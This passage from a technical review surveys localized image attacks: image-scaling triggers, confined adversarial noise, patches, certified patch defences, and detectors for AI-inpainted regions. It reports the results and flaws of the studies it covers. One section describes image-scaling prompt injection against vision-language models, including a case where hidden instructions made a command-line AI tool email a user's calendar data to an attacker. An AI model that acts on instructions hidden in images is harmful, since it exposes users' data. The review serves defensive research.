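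Quiring and colleagues therefore designed two filters that compare the images patch by patch. The patch-clean filter shrinks both the original image and its cleaned version, then cuts them into overlapping patches, 44 pixels on each side. It computes the PSNR for each pair of patches and subtracts the lowest value from the average. A large result means that cleaning changed one part of the picture much more than the rest. The 225-pixel trigger fills about 12% of a patch that contains it, so the mean squared difference there is about 26 times as large as it would be over the whole image.

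The targeted patch-clean filter operates on the full-size image, where the altered pixels are a small minority even within a patch. It compares only the pixels that the scaling algorithm uses and checks whether any patch stands out.

The researchers also tried using two segmentation methods to choose the regions. One often missed the trigger, and the other proposed so many candidate regions that false positives increased. A fixed grid of overlapping squares worked better than either.

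### How far accuracy fell

The test covered seven combinations of scaling algorithm and library: nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic in OpenCV and TensorFlow, and nearest-neighbour in Pillow. Quiring and colleagues started with 1,000 pairs of photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, and kept attacks that looked like the original at full size and shrank to the intended picture. This left 585 attack images for each combination. For the local attacks, they used the same 585 originals and added only the black box. They used another 585 photographs as untouched images.

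They used half of the images to set each detector's threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%, and the other half to test it.

The table shows the study's reported accuracy, averaged over the seven combinations, and the hit rates calculated with the formula for balanced accuracy.

| Detector | Accuracy, whole-image | Accuracy, local | Hit rate, whole-image | Hit rate, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
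| Peak spectrum | 99.90% | 89.81% | over 99% | 81% |
| Peak distance | 100% | 80.98% | 100% | 63% |
| Clean filter (median, SSIM) | 99.80% | 50.15% | over 99% | 1% |
| Shrink and re-enlarge (PSNR) | 98.54% | 49.68% | 98% | under 1% |
| Targeted patch-clean filter | 96.54% | 76.38% | 94% | 54% |
| Patch-clean filter | 49.95% | 75.72% | 0% | 53% |

The clean filter found nearly every whole-image attack but flagged local attacks hardly more often than untouched photographs. The patch-clean filter did the reverse. Its score depends on one patch differing from the others, and an attack that changes every patch leaves no unaltered patch for comparison. A defender who does not know the size of the altered region would need more than one kind of detector.

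Even peak spectrum, the best detector of local attacks, missed about one in five. It is hard to say how much of the fall in accuracy comes from concentrating the change, because the local attacks also changed the image much less in total. Before any attempt to evade detection, the average PSNR between attacked and original images was 23.5 decibels for whole-image attacks and 43.7 for local ones, so the mean squared change was roughly a hundred times larger for whole-image attacks. An attacker could not easily make up the difference inside the box, because each altered pixel would have to change about ten times as much and pixel values have a fixed range.

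In a second whole-image test, the attacker made fainter changes by blending the hidden picture into the shrunken image at 30% opacity instead of replacing the image. Both frequency methods still reached 99.7% accuracy, and the clean filter reached 93.47%. A 30% blend has about 9% of the squared change of a full replacement. That is still about 20 times the squared change of a full replacement in 0.45% of the area, if full replacements typically change each pixel by the same amount in both cases. The experiment therefore shows how well detectors perform on realistic local attacks, but does not compare local and whole-image attacks of equal strength.

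### Different triggers and scaling algorithms

Quiring and colleagues also tried a black circle of 305 pixels in the opposite corner and a rainbow-coloured box. These were the accuracies:

| Detector | Black box | Black circle | Rainbow box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak spectrum | 89.81% | 93.03% | 78.77% |
| Peak distance | 80.98% | 87.79% | 68.36% |
| Targeted patch-clean filter | 76.38% | 70.55% | 67.89% |
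| Patch-clean filter | 75.72% | 79.50% | 68.50% |

At a false-positive rate near 1%, peak spectrum detected about 87% of the circles and 59% of the rainbow boxes. The circle was easier to detect mainly because it was larger, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers shrank it. They attribute the lower rate for the rainbow box to its mixed colours, which produce weaker peaks. The formula predicts this because the height of a peak depends on the sum of the changes, so increases in some pixels cancel decreases in others.

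A defender does not need to know the trigger in advance. When the researchers tuned peak spectrum on one trigger and tested it on another, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

The scaling algorithm made a larger difference and affected the two kinds of detector in opposite ways. Bilinear and bicubic scaling use more pixels than nearest-neighbour scaling, so an attacker has to change more of them. These extra changes strengthen the peaks, and the accuracy of peak spectrum rose from 84.81% with nearest-neighbour to over 93% with bicubic scaling. They also leave the clean filters with more pixels to reconstruct. In OpenCV, the accuracy of the targeted patch-clean filter fell from 86.18% with nearest-neighbour to 56.48% with bicubic scaling. At a false-positive rate of 1%, those accuracies correspond to hit rates of about 73% and 14%, so the average of 54% describes neither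 case well.

Flagging an image when either peak spectrum or the targeted patch-clean filter detected an attack gave a hit rate of 86% with 2% false positives, but peak spectrum alone did almost as well with a looser threshold. Requiring at least two of the best three detectors to agree lowered the hit rate to 70% but produced no false positives. This stricter rule would suit someone screening a large collection, although its true false-positive rate could still be nearly 1%, because the test included only about 290 untouched images.

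A backdoor may survive if a defense misses a fifth of the triggers. In a separate experiment on small images, the researchers added a box as the trigger to some of the training images and measured how often it later produced the attacker's chosen label. It did so 97% of the time when 10% of the training images had the box, and 68% of the time when only 1% did. Removing 81% of the triggers from a dataset in which 10% of images had one would leave triggers in about 2% of the images.

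Attackers who know which detector they face can greatly weaken both frequency methods, so Quiring and colleagues recommend running spatial detectors alongside them.

### Newer systems and newer detectors

Research since 2023 has moved towards vision-language models, which answer questions about images and can follow written instructions in those images. An attacker can use scaling to hide such an instruction from the user. *Chameleon* (2025) reports success rates of 87–91% for scaling attacks on these models and leaves detection to future work.

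In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits published *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, which describes successful attacks on Genspark, an AI product, and on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface, its command-line tool and Google Assistant on an Android phone. In one case, a user uploaded an ordinary-looking picture to the command-line tool. The shrunken version contained instructions, and the system sent the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The tool's configuration let it do this without asking the user first.

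These demonstrations show that the attack works outside the laboratory, but Trail of Bits did not measure how often it succeeds or test any detector. Their example changes only the dark areas of a picture, so changing part of an image can be enough to deliver an instruction. Black Hat's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the listing for a follow-up conference talk, describes similar risks in other preprocessing steps, such as dithering and changes to audio.

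A human reviewer's main difficulty is that they may not see the same image as the model. Trail of Bits found that the command-line tool showed no preview, while the interface of Vertex AI Studio, Google's platform for developers, displayed the full-size image rather than the one the model received. *Image scaling attacks*, a study of traffic-sign recognition, describes the same problem in training data, where a person checking the images cannot see the trigger because the full-size input looks correct. Inspecting the full-size image carefully may not help, and a reviewer's failure to find the trigger there is little evidence of how well people notice small alterations that they can see.

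*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proposes ScaleGuard, a newer detector that uses this mismatch. A model reads the text in one large view of an image and in nine smaller views, made with three scaling algorithms at three sizes each. ScaleGuard rejects the image if text that is missing from the large view appears consistently in the smaller ones. It rejected 28 of 70 attack images and none of 70 clean ones, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 61.4% to 24.3%. With only 70 clean images, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 4%.

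ScaleGuard's hit rate of 40% is not comparable with the 2023 figures because the attack was different. Zhao and colleagues used an image generator to blend text into textured scenes such as foliage, so that a model could read it only after the image was greatly shrunk. The average success rate against four commercial models was 58.75% when the images shrank from 512 to 64 pixels across, but only 6.85% when they shrank to 224 pixels. The researchers did not compare local changes with whole-image ones, so the 2023 experiment is still the more direct evidence on how the two compare.

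### Preventing the attack

A defender can also block the attack without detecting it by using area scaling, which sets each pixel of the small image to the unweighted average of the block of pixels it replaces. Every pixel in the block then affects the result equally, so the attacker can no longer preserve the original picture in pixels that scaling ignores.

In 2020 Quiring and colleagues designed attacks against area scaling. They could still make the shrunken image match their target, but they had to overwrite much of the original, typically about half its pixels, and the hidden picture was visible at full size in every case. Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, which widen the window as the ratio grows, also gave good protection. The 36 participants in a user study always noticed the hidden picture in attacks on those two algorithms, but missed most attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow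 at ratios above 5. Kelly (2024), in *Image Scaling Attack Simulation*, also surveyed people who saw images altered this way.

If a system must keep a vulnerable algorithm, software can apply the median filter before shrinking the image. In the 2020 tests, this blocked every standard attack and restored the classifier's original answer for at least 99.6% of the attacked images. It left the answer unchanged for about 99% of untouched images. The filter takes longer than simple scaling but only about a tenth as long as running VGG19.

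These tests used whole-image attacks, but the protection should not weaken much when the attack is local. Area scaling works block by block, so to get one black pixel in the small image, an attacker has to darken the whole block it comes from, however small the altered region is. This would make a hidden trigger visible, but the trigger would cover only 0.45% of the picture, and a reviewer would still have to notice it.

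Robust scaling does not help against every attack of this kind. The images that Zhao and colleagues generated carry their message in coarse shapes, which averaging preserves. Area scaling lowered the attack's success rate only from 68% to 67%, and a median filter did no better. Trail of Bits advises against relying on the choice of algorithm. It recommends limiting upload size so that images don't need shrinking, or else always showing users the image that the model receives.

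Another reason to show people the model's version is that a person who labels the full-size image may rely on a detail that never reaches the model. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, constructed pairs of full-size images that have different correct answers but become identical, bit for bit, after shrinking. For example, under averaging, neighbouring pixels with values of 80 and 120 give the same result as two pixels with values of 100. Of the 20 preprocessing set-ups they examined, 17 allowed such pairs. Area scaling does not prevent them, because at the ratios studied it is equivalent to a method that allows them. A detector that receives only the shrunken image cannot tell which image in a pair it came from.

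A preview shows the reviewer the same scaled image that the model receives, but the reviewer still has to search it for the altered part. The black box from the 2023 experiments would be 15 pixels wide in a 224-by-224-pixel preview, and a hidden instruction might be only a few words in one corner. Trail of Bits therefore regard confirmation as a stronger defence than inspection, and recommend that text inside an image should never be able to start a sensitive action without the user's explicit approval.

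## Adversarial noise and patches confined to a region

Unlike image-scaling attacks, masked noise and adversarial patches directly change the pixels a model receives, so confining them to a region leaves the attacker fewer pixels with which to alter the model's output. The attacker then has to change each pixel more or accept more failures.

### What confinement costs the attacker

Reddy and Gujral measured this cost on 50 ImageNet photographs and one image classifier, InceptionV3. They ran three standard attacks, first on the whole image and then inside central regions of decreasing size:

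- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel once by the same amount, in the direction that increases the model's error.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of the same kind and keeps each pixel within a fixed distance of its original value.
- C&W, the attack of Carlini and Wagner, searches for noise that changes the label while keeping the sum of the squared changes small.

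| Mask | FGSM success | PGD success | C&W success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76% | 100% | 82% |
| 75% | 72% | 100% | 88% |
| 50% | 60% | 84% | 82% |
| 25% | 22% | 36% | 72% |

With the smallest mask, PGD succeeded on about a third of the images and needed about 24 times as many steps. The range of its noise, from the largest decrease in a pixel value to the largest increase, rose by 289%. C&W succeeded on only five fewer of the 50 images, a difference that could be due to chance. It needed about seven times as many steps, and the range of its noise rose by 114%. The FGSM results are not comparable with the other two because Reddy and Gujral counted FGSM as successful if it halved the model's confidence in its original answer, even if the label stayed the same.

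Two of the paper's figures do not fit its description of the experiment. FGSM changes every pixel inside the mask by the same amount, so the average change over the whole image should be proportional to the mask's area. A 25% mask should therefore reduce the average by 75%, but the paper reports a fall of 93.7%. A square a quarter of the image's width, which covers about 6% of its area, would produce almost exactly that fall. The other two masks fit the same pattern, so the regions were probably smaller than stated.

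The second problem is that PGD's range rose by 289%. With the stated settings, one step moves a pixel by 0.01 and the limit is 0.02 in either direction, so the range could at most double. If the software did not enforce the limit, PGD could have partly made up for the smaller region with stronger noise, and an attack kept within the limit might have succeeded less than 36% of the time.

### Whether confined noise is harder to notice

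Reddy and Gujral conclude that local noise is less perceptible, mainly because the average change per pixel fell by 70% for PGD and 60% for C&W with the smallest mask. Much of that fall comes from counting the untouched pixels outside the mask. Inside the mask, the average change rose about 1.2-fold for PGD and 1.6-fold for C&W when the mask covered 25% of the image, and about 4.7-fold and 6.3-fold when it covered 6%.

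The two image-similarity measures, PSNR and SSIM, give little support to the conclusion. They barely changed for PGD and C&W, and they improved for FGSM, but that attack mostly stopped working. An unchanged PSNR would mean that the total squared change stayed the same while the region shrank. This is the fixed-energy case, in which concentrating the change hides it from an averaging detector but exposes it to the maximum rule. However, the PSNR figures may be wrong. For FGSM, PSNR should have risen by at least 6 decibels with the smallest mask, but the paper reports a change of a tiny fraction of one percent.

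In their experiment, Reddy and Gujral did not show the images to people or run a detector on them. They say that the effect of local noise on existing defences "remains unexplored".

Ozbulak and colleagues had left the same question to future work in 2020. They tested transfer, in which noise computed on one model also misleads another. They started with whole-image attacks that already transferred, 2,000 for each pair of models, and repeated them with the noise confined to a region. On average, 76% still transferred. The choice of region mattered as well as its size. When they used AlexNet to attack ResNet-50, the average straight-line distance from the original image was 6.39 for whole-image noise, 5.33 for noise in a central square, and 10.1 for noise in a frame around the edge. The square and the frame each covered about a sixth of the image.

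*LaVAN* (2018), which Reddy and Gujral cite as a forerunner, showed that clearly visible noise in a small area could mislead classifiers even when that area was away from the main object. A defender therefore cannot check only the centre of a picture.

### Patches that blend into the photograph

Early patches were conspicuous, and many defences rely on that. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) designed an "invisible adversarial patch" to test this reliance. The method looks for a place where the model is easy to influence and the photograph's texture can hide changes. It then adjusts the brightness of the original pixels there without changing their base colour, and penalises changes that people would easily notice.

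The IAP patch is 84 pixels square in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 14% of the area. It made a ResNet-50 classifier label ImageNet photographs "toaster" 99.5% of the time. LaVAN succeeded 100% of the time with a patch of the same size, but its changes left almost none of the original structure. On SSIM, a measure of structural similarity where 1 is a perfect match, the altered region scored 0.01 for LaVAN and 0.94 for IAP.

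Dutta and Zhang then passed the attacked images through six defences designed for patches. These try to find the patch and remove or repair it before the classifier sees the image. The table gives the share of attacks that still produced the answer "toaster":

| Defence | Original adversarial patch (2017) | LaVAN | Masked PGD | IAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | 46.8% | 50.9% | 68.2% | 78.6% |
| Jujutsu | 0.0% | 0.3% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
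| SAC | 2.7% | 3.8% | 11.6% | 100% |
| DW | 1.4% | 54.0% | 79.0% | 89.8% |
| DIFFender | 35.5% | 53.2% | 95.7% | 99.8% |
| DiffPAD | 33.2% | 39.8% | 92.1% | 98.6% |

Jujutsu stopped nearly every conspicuous patch and almost none of the fainter ones. SAC, which uses a network trained to outline patches, also stopped most of the masked PGD noise but missed IAP completely. All the attacks covered the same share of the image, so these differences come from the appearance of the altered region, not its size.

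One reason for the failures is that several defences look for the part of the image that most attracts the classifier's attention, assuming that a patch works by drawing attention to itself. In about 70% of the IAP images, however, the point of highest attention was outside the patch.

The result has limits. The attacker had full access to the classifier, and the main test used a single patch size. Dutta and Zhang say the attack becomes less effective as the patch gets smaller. They did not test any certified defence, which comes with a mathematical guarantee.

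### Looking for a region with too much influence

A detector can also ignore a patch's appearance and measure how much the model's answer depends on one small area. Li and colleagues built such a detector, TaintRadar, in 2021. Their method, critical region analysis, is based on the observation that when software blanks out the most influential pixels, the model's original answer drops down its ranking of possible labels faster in an attacked image than in an untouched one. The drop is slower in an untouched image because the evidence for the answer comes from several places, such as an animal's ear and tail.

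TaintRadar works in four steps:

1. It estimates which region contributes most to the model's answer and fills that region with a neutral pattern.
2. It finds the labels whose scores rise most after the filling. These are the labels that the region was suppressing.
3. For each of those labels, it finds the pixels that suppress it, and keeps only the pixels common to all of them. A patch suppresses many labels from one place, so the overlap is large. In an untouched image, the overlap is small.
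4. It fills the overlap and flags the image if the original answer falls by more than a set number of ranks.

Li and colleagues set the detector's two adjustable parameters using only unaltered images, aiming for a 6% false-positive rate, and measured 6.25% on 400 new ones. The detector caught between 91.5% and 99.7% of patches generated at one fixed size and placed in the bottom right corner. It caught between 79% and 96% of patches designed to work at several sizes and placed at random. Random placement makes detection harder because a patch may cover the object itself, leaving little evidence for the original label. Reducing the false-positive rate to 3% lowered the detection rate by at most four percentage points.

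The method did worse on faces, catching 73% of attacks that used adversarial spectacle frames, with 5.5% false positives. A face-recognition model relies heavily on one compact area even in an untouched photograph, so an attacked face looks less unusual to the detector. SentiNet, an earlier detector, caught under 1% of these attacks. It pastes the suspicious region onto other pictures to check whether it misleads the model there too, but the spectacles worked only for particular people.

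TaintRadar does not require a patch's size, shape or position, but it assumes that the attack is compact and that the evidence in untouched images is spread out. It can detect more than one patch, and caught 91.5% of attacks that placed the same patch in two corners. It was also fairly effective against attackers who knew how it worked. When they chose a target label that the model already ranked highly, TaintRadar still caught 92% of general-purpose patches and 68% of patches made for a single kind of object. Li and colleagues did not test it against an attack like IAP, which appeared four years later. IAP's patch usually lies away from the point of highest attention, which suggests that TaintRadar's first step could fail against it.

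### Defences with a guarantee

Attackers often defeat a defence once they know how it works. A certified defence avoids this problem by proving that no patch within stated limits can change its answer, whatever the patch contains. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests the best-known example, PatchCleanser (2022).

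PatchCleanser covers parts of the image with blank squares from a grid, which are large enough and close enough together that any allowed patch fits entirely under at least one. For a patch 5 pixels wide, Saxena and colleagues used 36 squares, each 9 pixels wide, with the centers of neighboring squares 5 pixels apart.

The software first classifies 36 copies of the image, each with one square covered. If they all receive the same label, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each copy with a minority label and covers a second square, trying every position. If the first square hid the patch, the label should stay the same wherever the second square is placed, but if the first square missed the patch, the false label will change when the second square covers it. The software therefore returns a minority label only if it stays the same for every second square. Otherwise it returns the majority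 label.

This reasoning holds only if the classifier can still recognise the object with two squares covered. To certify an untouched image, the software makes a copy for each of the 666 ways to cover one or two squares and classifies them all. If every copy gets the right label, no single patch of the allowed size can change the result.

Traffic signs often fail this check. The patch covered 2.4% of the image, but one blank square was large enough to hide the digits on a speed-limit sign. With normally trained classifiers, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of 2,000 test images. Against actual patches it slightly lowered accuracy, from 76.6% with no defence to 74.6% for the better classifier. After Saxena and colleagues trained the classifiers on images with pairs of squares covered, the certified share rose to 53.5% to 60.0%, and the better classifier's accuracy against actual patches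 rose to 85.7%.

Ordinary photographs are easier to certify. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, report that PatchCleanser with a strong classifier certified 66.4% of ImageNet photographs against a patch covering 1% of the image, 62.1% at 2% and 59.0% at 3%. CertMask needs only one round of covering and reaches 75.5% at 2%, but its decision rule seems to leave a gap, so the PatchCleanser figures are more reliable as guarantees. Every possible patch lies under exactly six squares, and the software looks for a label that appears exactly six times. A patch could defeat this rule by leaving the right label in a seventh copy and putting one wrong label in all the rest, because the software would then take a majority vote, which the wrong label would win.

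All these figures assume one patch of known maximum size. Defending against a second patch requires more squares in each copy, which leaves less of the picture to recognise. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that two leading certified methods could not certify any image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels, each less than 5% of the area. An IAP patch covers 14% of the area, while certified defences usually allow for 1% to 3%.

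### Certifying an image that may already contain a patch

A certificate of this kind protects the model's answer but doesn't show whether an image contains a patch. To detect patches, certified detection raises a warning if covering any one square of the image changes the label. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) explains that PatchGuard++ uses a related idea inside the network. Each internal measurement depends on only a small part of the picture, so a patch can corrupt only a few of them. The software masks groups of these measurements in turn and looks for a pattern in the predictions that indicates a patch.

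PatchCleanser's certificate applies to an image known to be untouched, which a reviewer who receives an image of unknown origin cannot assume. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the untouched version of an image would pass the certification check, a version whose label a patch has changed cannot pass it. The check could therefore be used to detect patches, but it would raise many false alarms. In their ImageNet test with patches covering 0.5% of the image, PatchCURE, a faster relative of PatchCleanser, labelled 81.6% of untouched photographs correctly and certified 63.5%. The check would wrongly flag the 18% that were labelled correctly but not certified.

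Their own method, MRCert, covers up to four squares at a time so that it can certify images that already contain a patch. They attacked 500 ImageNet photographs and looked at those in which the patch had changed the classifier's answer. MRCert recovered and certified the right label for 35.1% of these with the smaller patch and 24.8% with a patch of 2%. PatchCURE often recovered the right label but could not certify it for any of them.

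### Benchmarks of patch defences

Two recent benchmarks tested how well defences handle patches their designers did not anticipate. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) studied image-level detection, using ten patches and photographs from two public collections. When detectors were tested on the same patch they had trained on, the highest accuracy was about 99%. When they trained on one patch and were tested on the other nine, the best average accuracy was 79.9% on one collection and 76.9% on the other. The detectors that did best on familiar patches lost the most accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Adding ordinary camera-like noise to the test images lowered the best remaining detector's accuracy by another five or six percentage points.

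Some of the "99%" results may therefore measure how well a detector recognises a particular patch. Even the lower figures come from visible patches that no attacker had adapted to evade the detector.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a larger benchmark with 94 types of patch and 94,000 images. The patches attack models that find people in pictures, usually by making the model miss a person. Performance is measured by average precision, a score out of 100 for how well the model finds people. Under attack, the mean score was 30.7 without a defence. The three best of the nine defences in the main comparison, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to about 76, and the weakest to about 56.

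Zheng and colleagues also measured how well the defences located patches. NAPGuard was clearly the best at this, but NutNet, which was only average, protected the models best. Larger patches were easier to locate but did more damage after the defence was applied. A good localisation score is therefore a poor guide to whether a defence protects the model, though it is the score that matters if a person has to inspect the marked region.

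Defences located patches much less accurately when the patches looked like natural images. Accuracy was measured as the overlap between the marked and true regions, as a percentage of their combined area. Between a standard noisy patch and one natural-looking type, it fell from 77% to 11% for NAPGuard and from 21% to under 0.1% for SAC. The natural-looking type was also a weaker attack, since the models' average precision without a defence was 73 under it and 37 under the noisy patch.

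Zheng and colleagues attribute the difficulty to training data with too few patches of this kind. Retraining three defences on their wider collection raised average precision by about 15 points and also helped against two patch types absent from the collection's training set. SAC's score against one of these rose from 4 to 71.

Their test with several patches also covered two certified defences. With one patch, these scored about 69 on one of the models, compared with 87 for NutNet. With two patches, both certified and uncertified defences lost a few points at most. The benchmark gives no certified results for three patches, and the computation needed to check every combination of positions grows very quickly with the number of patches. The uncertified defences kept working with three patches. However, they have no guarantee, and attackers who knew the defence could get past many of them.

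### Locality and visibility

These studies do not establish that confining an attack to a region makes it harder to detect. Two of them, by Reddy and Gujral and by Ozbulak and colleagues, varied the region but ran no detectors. The patch studies ran detectors but did not compare the patches with a whole-image version of the same attack. Quiring and colleagues made that comparison for image-scaling attacks, but none of the studies in this section made it for noise or patches.

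The evidence supports a narrower claim, that confining an attack to a region changes which detector works. A small region has to influence the model strongly, and a detector that looks for such influence can catch more than 90% of conspicuous patches without knowing where they are. An attacker can avoid this by making the change fainter, but then usually needs more space. Dutta and Zhang found that larger patches were both more successful and less visible. Hiding from a patch detector may therefore require a less local attack, which a detector that gathers weak evidence over a wide area might find more easily. Dutta and Zhang did not test this possibility, since they tested only defences built for patches.

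## AI-edited regions and the detectors that miss them

Most detectors of AI-generated images are trained on fully generated images, and they often fail when a tool generates only one region of a photograph. The region may be too small to affect the score for the whole image, as in the dilution argument. Another possible explanation is that the detector relies only on a faint trace that the editing tool leaves across the entire picture, rather than on the generated content.

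If size explains the misses, a detector should search the image in smaller pieces. If the detector instead relies on the trace, its good results on ordinary edits are weak evidence that it can detect edits that leave the rest of the photograph unchanged.

### Why inpainting changes pixels outside the mask

Most current inpainting tools use latent diffusion. The encoder half of an autoencoder compresses the photograph into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent representation. A generator replaces the part of the grid under the mask, and the autoencoder's decoder turns the whole grid back into pixels. The decoder therefore redraws the background even if the generator leaves every number outside the mask unchanged.

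The redrawn background lacks some of the original's fine detail. Let $x$ be the photograph and $z$ its compressed version. Many slightly different photographs compress to the same $z$, and a decoder trained to minimise squared error does best by producing their average, $m(z)$. The variation among photographs splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \mathrm{Var}(m(z)) + \mathbb{E}\left[(x - m(z))^2\right].$$

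The first term on the right is the variation the decoder can reproduce, and the second is the variation it loses. Random noise from the camera sensor is mostly in the second term, because the compressed version can store little of it. Sensor noise is strongest at high frequencies, so the redrawn picture has less high-frequency variation than the original.

Real autoencoders also train on goals other than squared error, so Nebioglu and colleagues tested the argument on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used image generator. They passed photographs through its autoencoder without editing them. This reproduced 97.3% of the change that inpainting makes to the background's frequency spectrum. Running the generator with the background's latent values frozen added only 1.6 percentage points. In a standard inpainted image, 43% of the total pixel change lay outside the mask.

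### Accuracy after restoring the background

To find out how much detectors depend on this trace, Nebioglu and colleagues built 30,000 matched sets of three images: an untouched photograph, a standard inpainted version, and that version with its original background restored. The photographs show faces, city streets, rooms and everyday scenes, and three inpainting models made the edits. The median mask covered about 4% of the image, and about three quarters of the masks covered 20% or less. All the images went through the same JPEG compression so that detectors could not use the file format as a clue.

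The table shows seven of the 16 systems tested. Hive Moderation and Sightengine are commercial services, each tested on 1,000 images. The designers of DDA and B-Free tried to remove misleading differences between the real and generated images used in training.

| Detector | Accuracy, standard inpainting | Accuracy, background restored | Hit rate, standard inpainting | Hit rate, background restored |
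|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% | 89.0% | 11.4% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% | 97.9% | 19.5% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% | 97.5% | 64.9% |
| Hive Moderation | 91.4% | 54.8% | 83.4% | 10.2% |
| Sightengine | 92.6% | 55.5% | 86.2% | 12.0% |
| C2P-CLIP | 69.6% | 56.2% | 66.0% | 38.1% |
| UnivFD | 55.2% | 55.0% | 15.9% | 15.4% |

The divergence argument predicted that restoration would make detection harder, but not that accuracy would fall this far. With an accuracy of 55%, Corvi2023 and the two commercial services were passing almost every image as unedited rather than guessing. Their false-positive rates, calculated from the reported precision and hit rates, stayed at about 1% or less. A looser threshold would not help much, because their AUROCs on the restored images were only 0.52 to 0.59. More than 90% of the images they flagged really were edited, so anyone who checked only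 those images would not notice the edits the detectors missed.

Across all 16 systems, the detectors that did best on standard inpainting lost the most accuracy. This is partly because a detector that starts at 55% can lose only five points before it reaches chance. A nearly unchanged score therefore doesn't show that a detector like UnivFD is robust.

Restored backgrounds are common in practice. Photoshop's Generative Fill, for example, keeps the original pixels outside the selected area. Corvi2023 scored 58.1% on its unmodified output, and B-Free scored 82.9%. A user can therefore defeat a detector without knowing it exists. Ordinary damage to an image affected the commercial services less. After stronger JPEG compression, for instance, Sightengine still scored 83% and Hive Moderation 88.5%.

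### Separating the edit from its background

A restored image differs from a standard inpainted one in more than its background. It also has a seam where new pixels meet old ones, and it mixes two kinds of pixels that a detector may never have seen together. To separate these factors, Nebioglu and colleagues made versions of the images that combined generated content, a redrawn background and a seam in different ways. These are the shares that Corvi2023 called fake:

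| Image | Generated content | Redrawn background | Seam | Called fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | No | No | No | 1% |
| Photograph passed through the autoencoder | No | Yes | No | 91% |
| Redrawn background, original pixels in the masked region | No | Yes | Yes | 88% |
| Standard inpainting | Yes | Yes | No | 89% |
| Inpainting with the original background restored | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
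| RePaint, which inpaints without an autoencoder | Yes | No | No | 10% |

The detector called an image fake about 90% of the time when the background was redrawn and about 10% or less when it was not. Replacing all the generated content with original pixels lowered the rate only from 89% to 88%. Blending or softening the seam in seven different ways also made little difference, and accuracy stayed between 53% and 62%.

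The paper treats "real" as the correct answer for every row, but the last three rows contain generated content, so a low rate there means the detector missed the edit. The second row shows the opposite error, calling a photograph fake when nobody had changed what it depicts. DDA did this for 94% of these photographs, C2P-CLIP for 68%, and SPAI, another detector, for 61%. But C2P-CLIP and SPAI also flag about 27% and 42% of untouched photographs, so the autoencoder accounts for only part of their errors.

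These false alarms matter to people who use AI tools for harmless improvements. *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which detectors flagged authentic photographs after a generative model had processed them without changing their meaning.

A second test hid part of each image. Corvi2023 scored 94.9% when it saw only the background of standard inpainted images, about the same as on whole images. It scored about 75% when it saw only the masked region, whether or not the original background had been restored around it. The region therefore contains evidence that this detector can use, but most of it is lost when the detector gives one score for the whole restored image.

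The background-only scores in this test look wrong. A restored background is identical to the original photograph's, so a detector given only backgrounds should score exactly 50%. The reported scores range from 43% to 62%, which suggests that the researchers prepared the two classes differently. The discrepancy is small compared with Corvi2023's drop from 94.9% to 56.1%.

### How much the size of the region matters

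B-Free was the most successful detector on restored images, and its results by mask size show that both explanations are partly right:

| Mask area | Hit rate, standard inpainting | Hit rate, background restored |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | 95% | 51% |
| 10–20% | 98% | 65% |
| 20–40% | 99.5% | 90% |
| Over 40% | 100% | 99% |

In the smallest group, restoring the background lowered B-Free's hit rate by 44 percentage points. Both versions contain the same generated pixels in a region of the same size, so region size cannot explain the gap. B-Free must have used the background to detect many of the standard edits.

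The size of the edit does explain the differences down the last column. Once the background is authentic, the only evidence left is in the edited region and its border, and a larger region provides more of it. The trace had hidden this effect because it made even the smallest edits easy to detect. The best reported predictor of whether B-Free flags an edited image changes in the same way. With standard inpainting, it is the amount of fine detail in the original photograph's background, and with the background restored, it is the area of the mask.

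B-Free detects only 56% of edits with masks covering up to 20% of the image, but it flags just 2–3% of untouched photographs. Its balanced accuracy on these images is therefore about 77%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Nebioglu and colleagues describe the result as a collapse towards chance, but the 56% they cite is a hit rate, which doesn't account for the few false alarms.

B-Free's design may explain its advantage. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024), which introduced the detector, included inpainted images with restored backgrounds in the training data. B-Free also processes crops 504 pixels wide instead of shrinking the whole image, so a small edit takes up more of its input.

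*Detecting Localized Deepfakes* tested how the size of an edited region affects detectors trained only on real and fully generated images. Each detector resized the whole image and gave it a single score. The test used 337,272 edited images and 30,620 real ones. For masks covering less than 5% of the image, all three detectors had an AUROC near 0.5, which is chance level. Results improved substantially for masks above 20%. The best detector, based on the vision model DINOv3, did as well on edits covering about 65% of the image as on fully generated images. The detector based on the older DINOv2 did so only when edits covered more than 80%.

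The editing tools in this test also differed in their typical mask size, which makes the two effects hard to separate:

| Editing tool | Average mask area | AUROC, DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| LaMa, BrushNet, PowerPaint, MAT | 56.4% | 0.88–0.90 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 36.9% | 0.83 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 9.8% | 0.67 |
| Adobe Firefly | 5.5% | 0.43 |
| FLUX.1, three versions | 5.5% | 0.41–0.45 |

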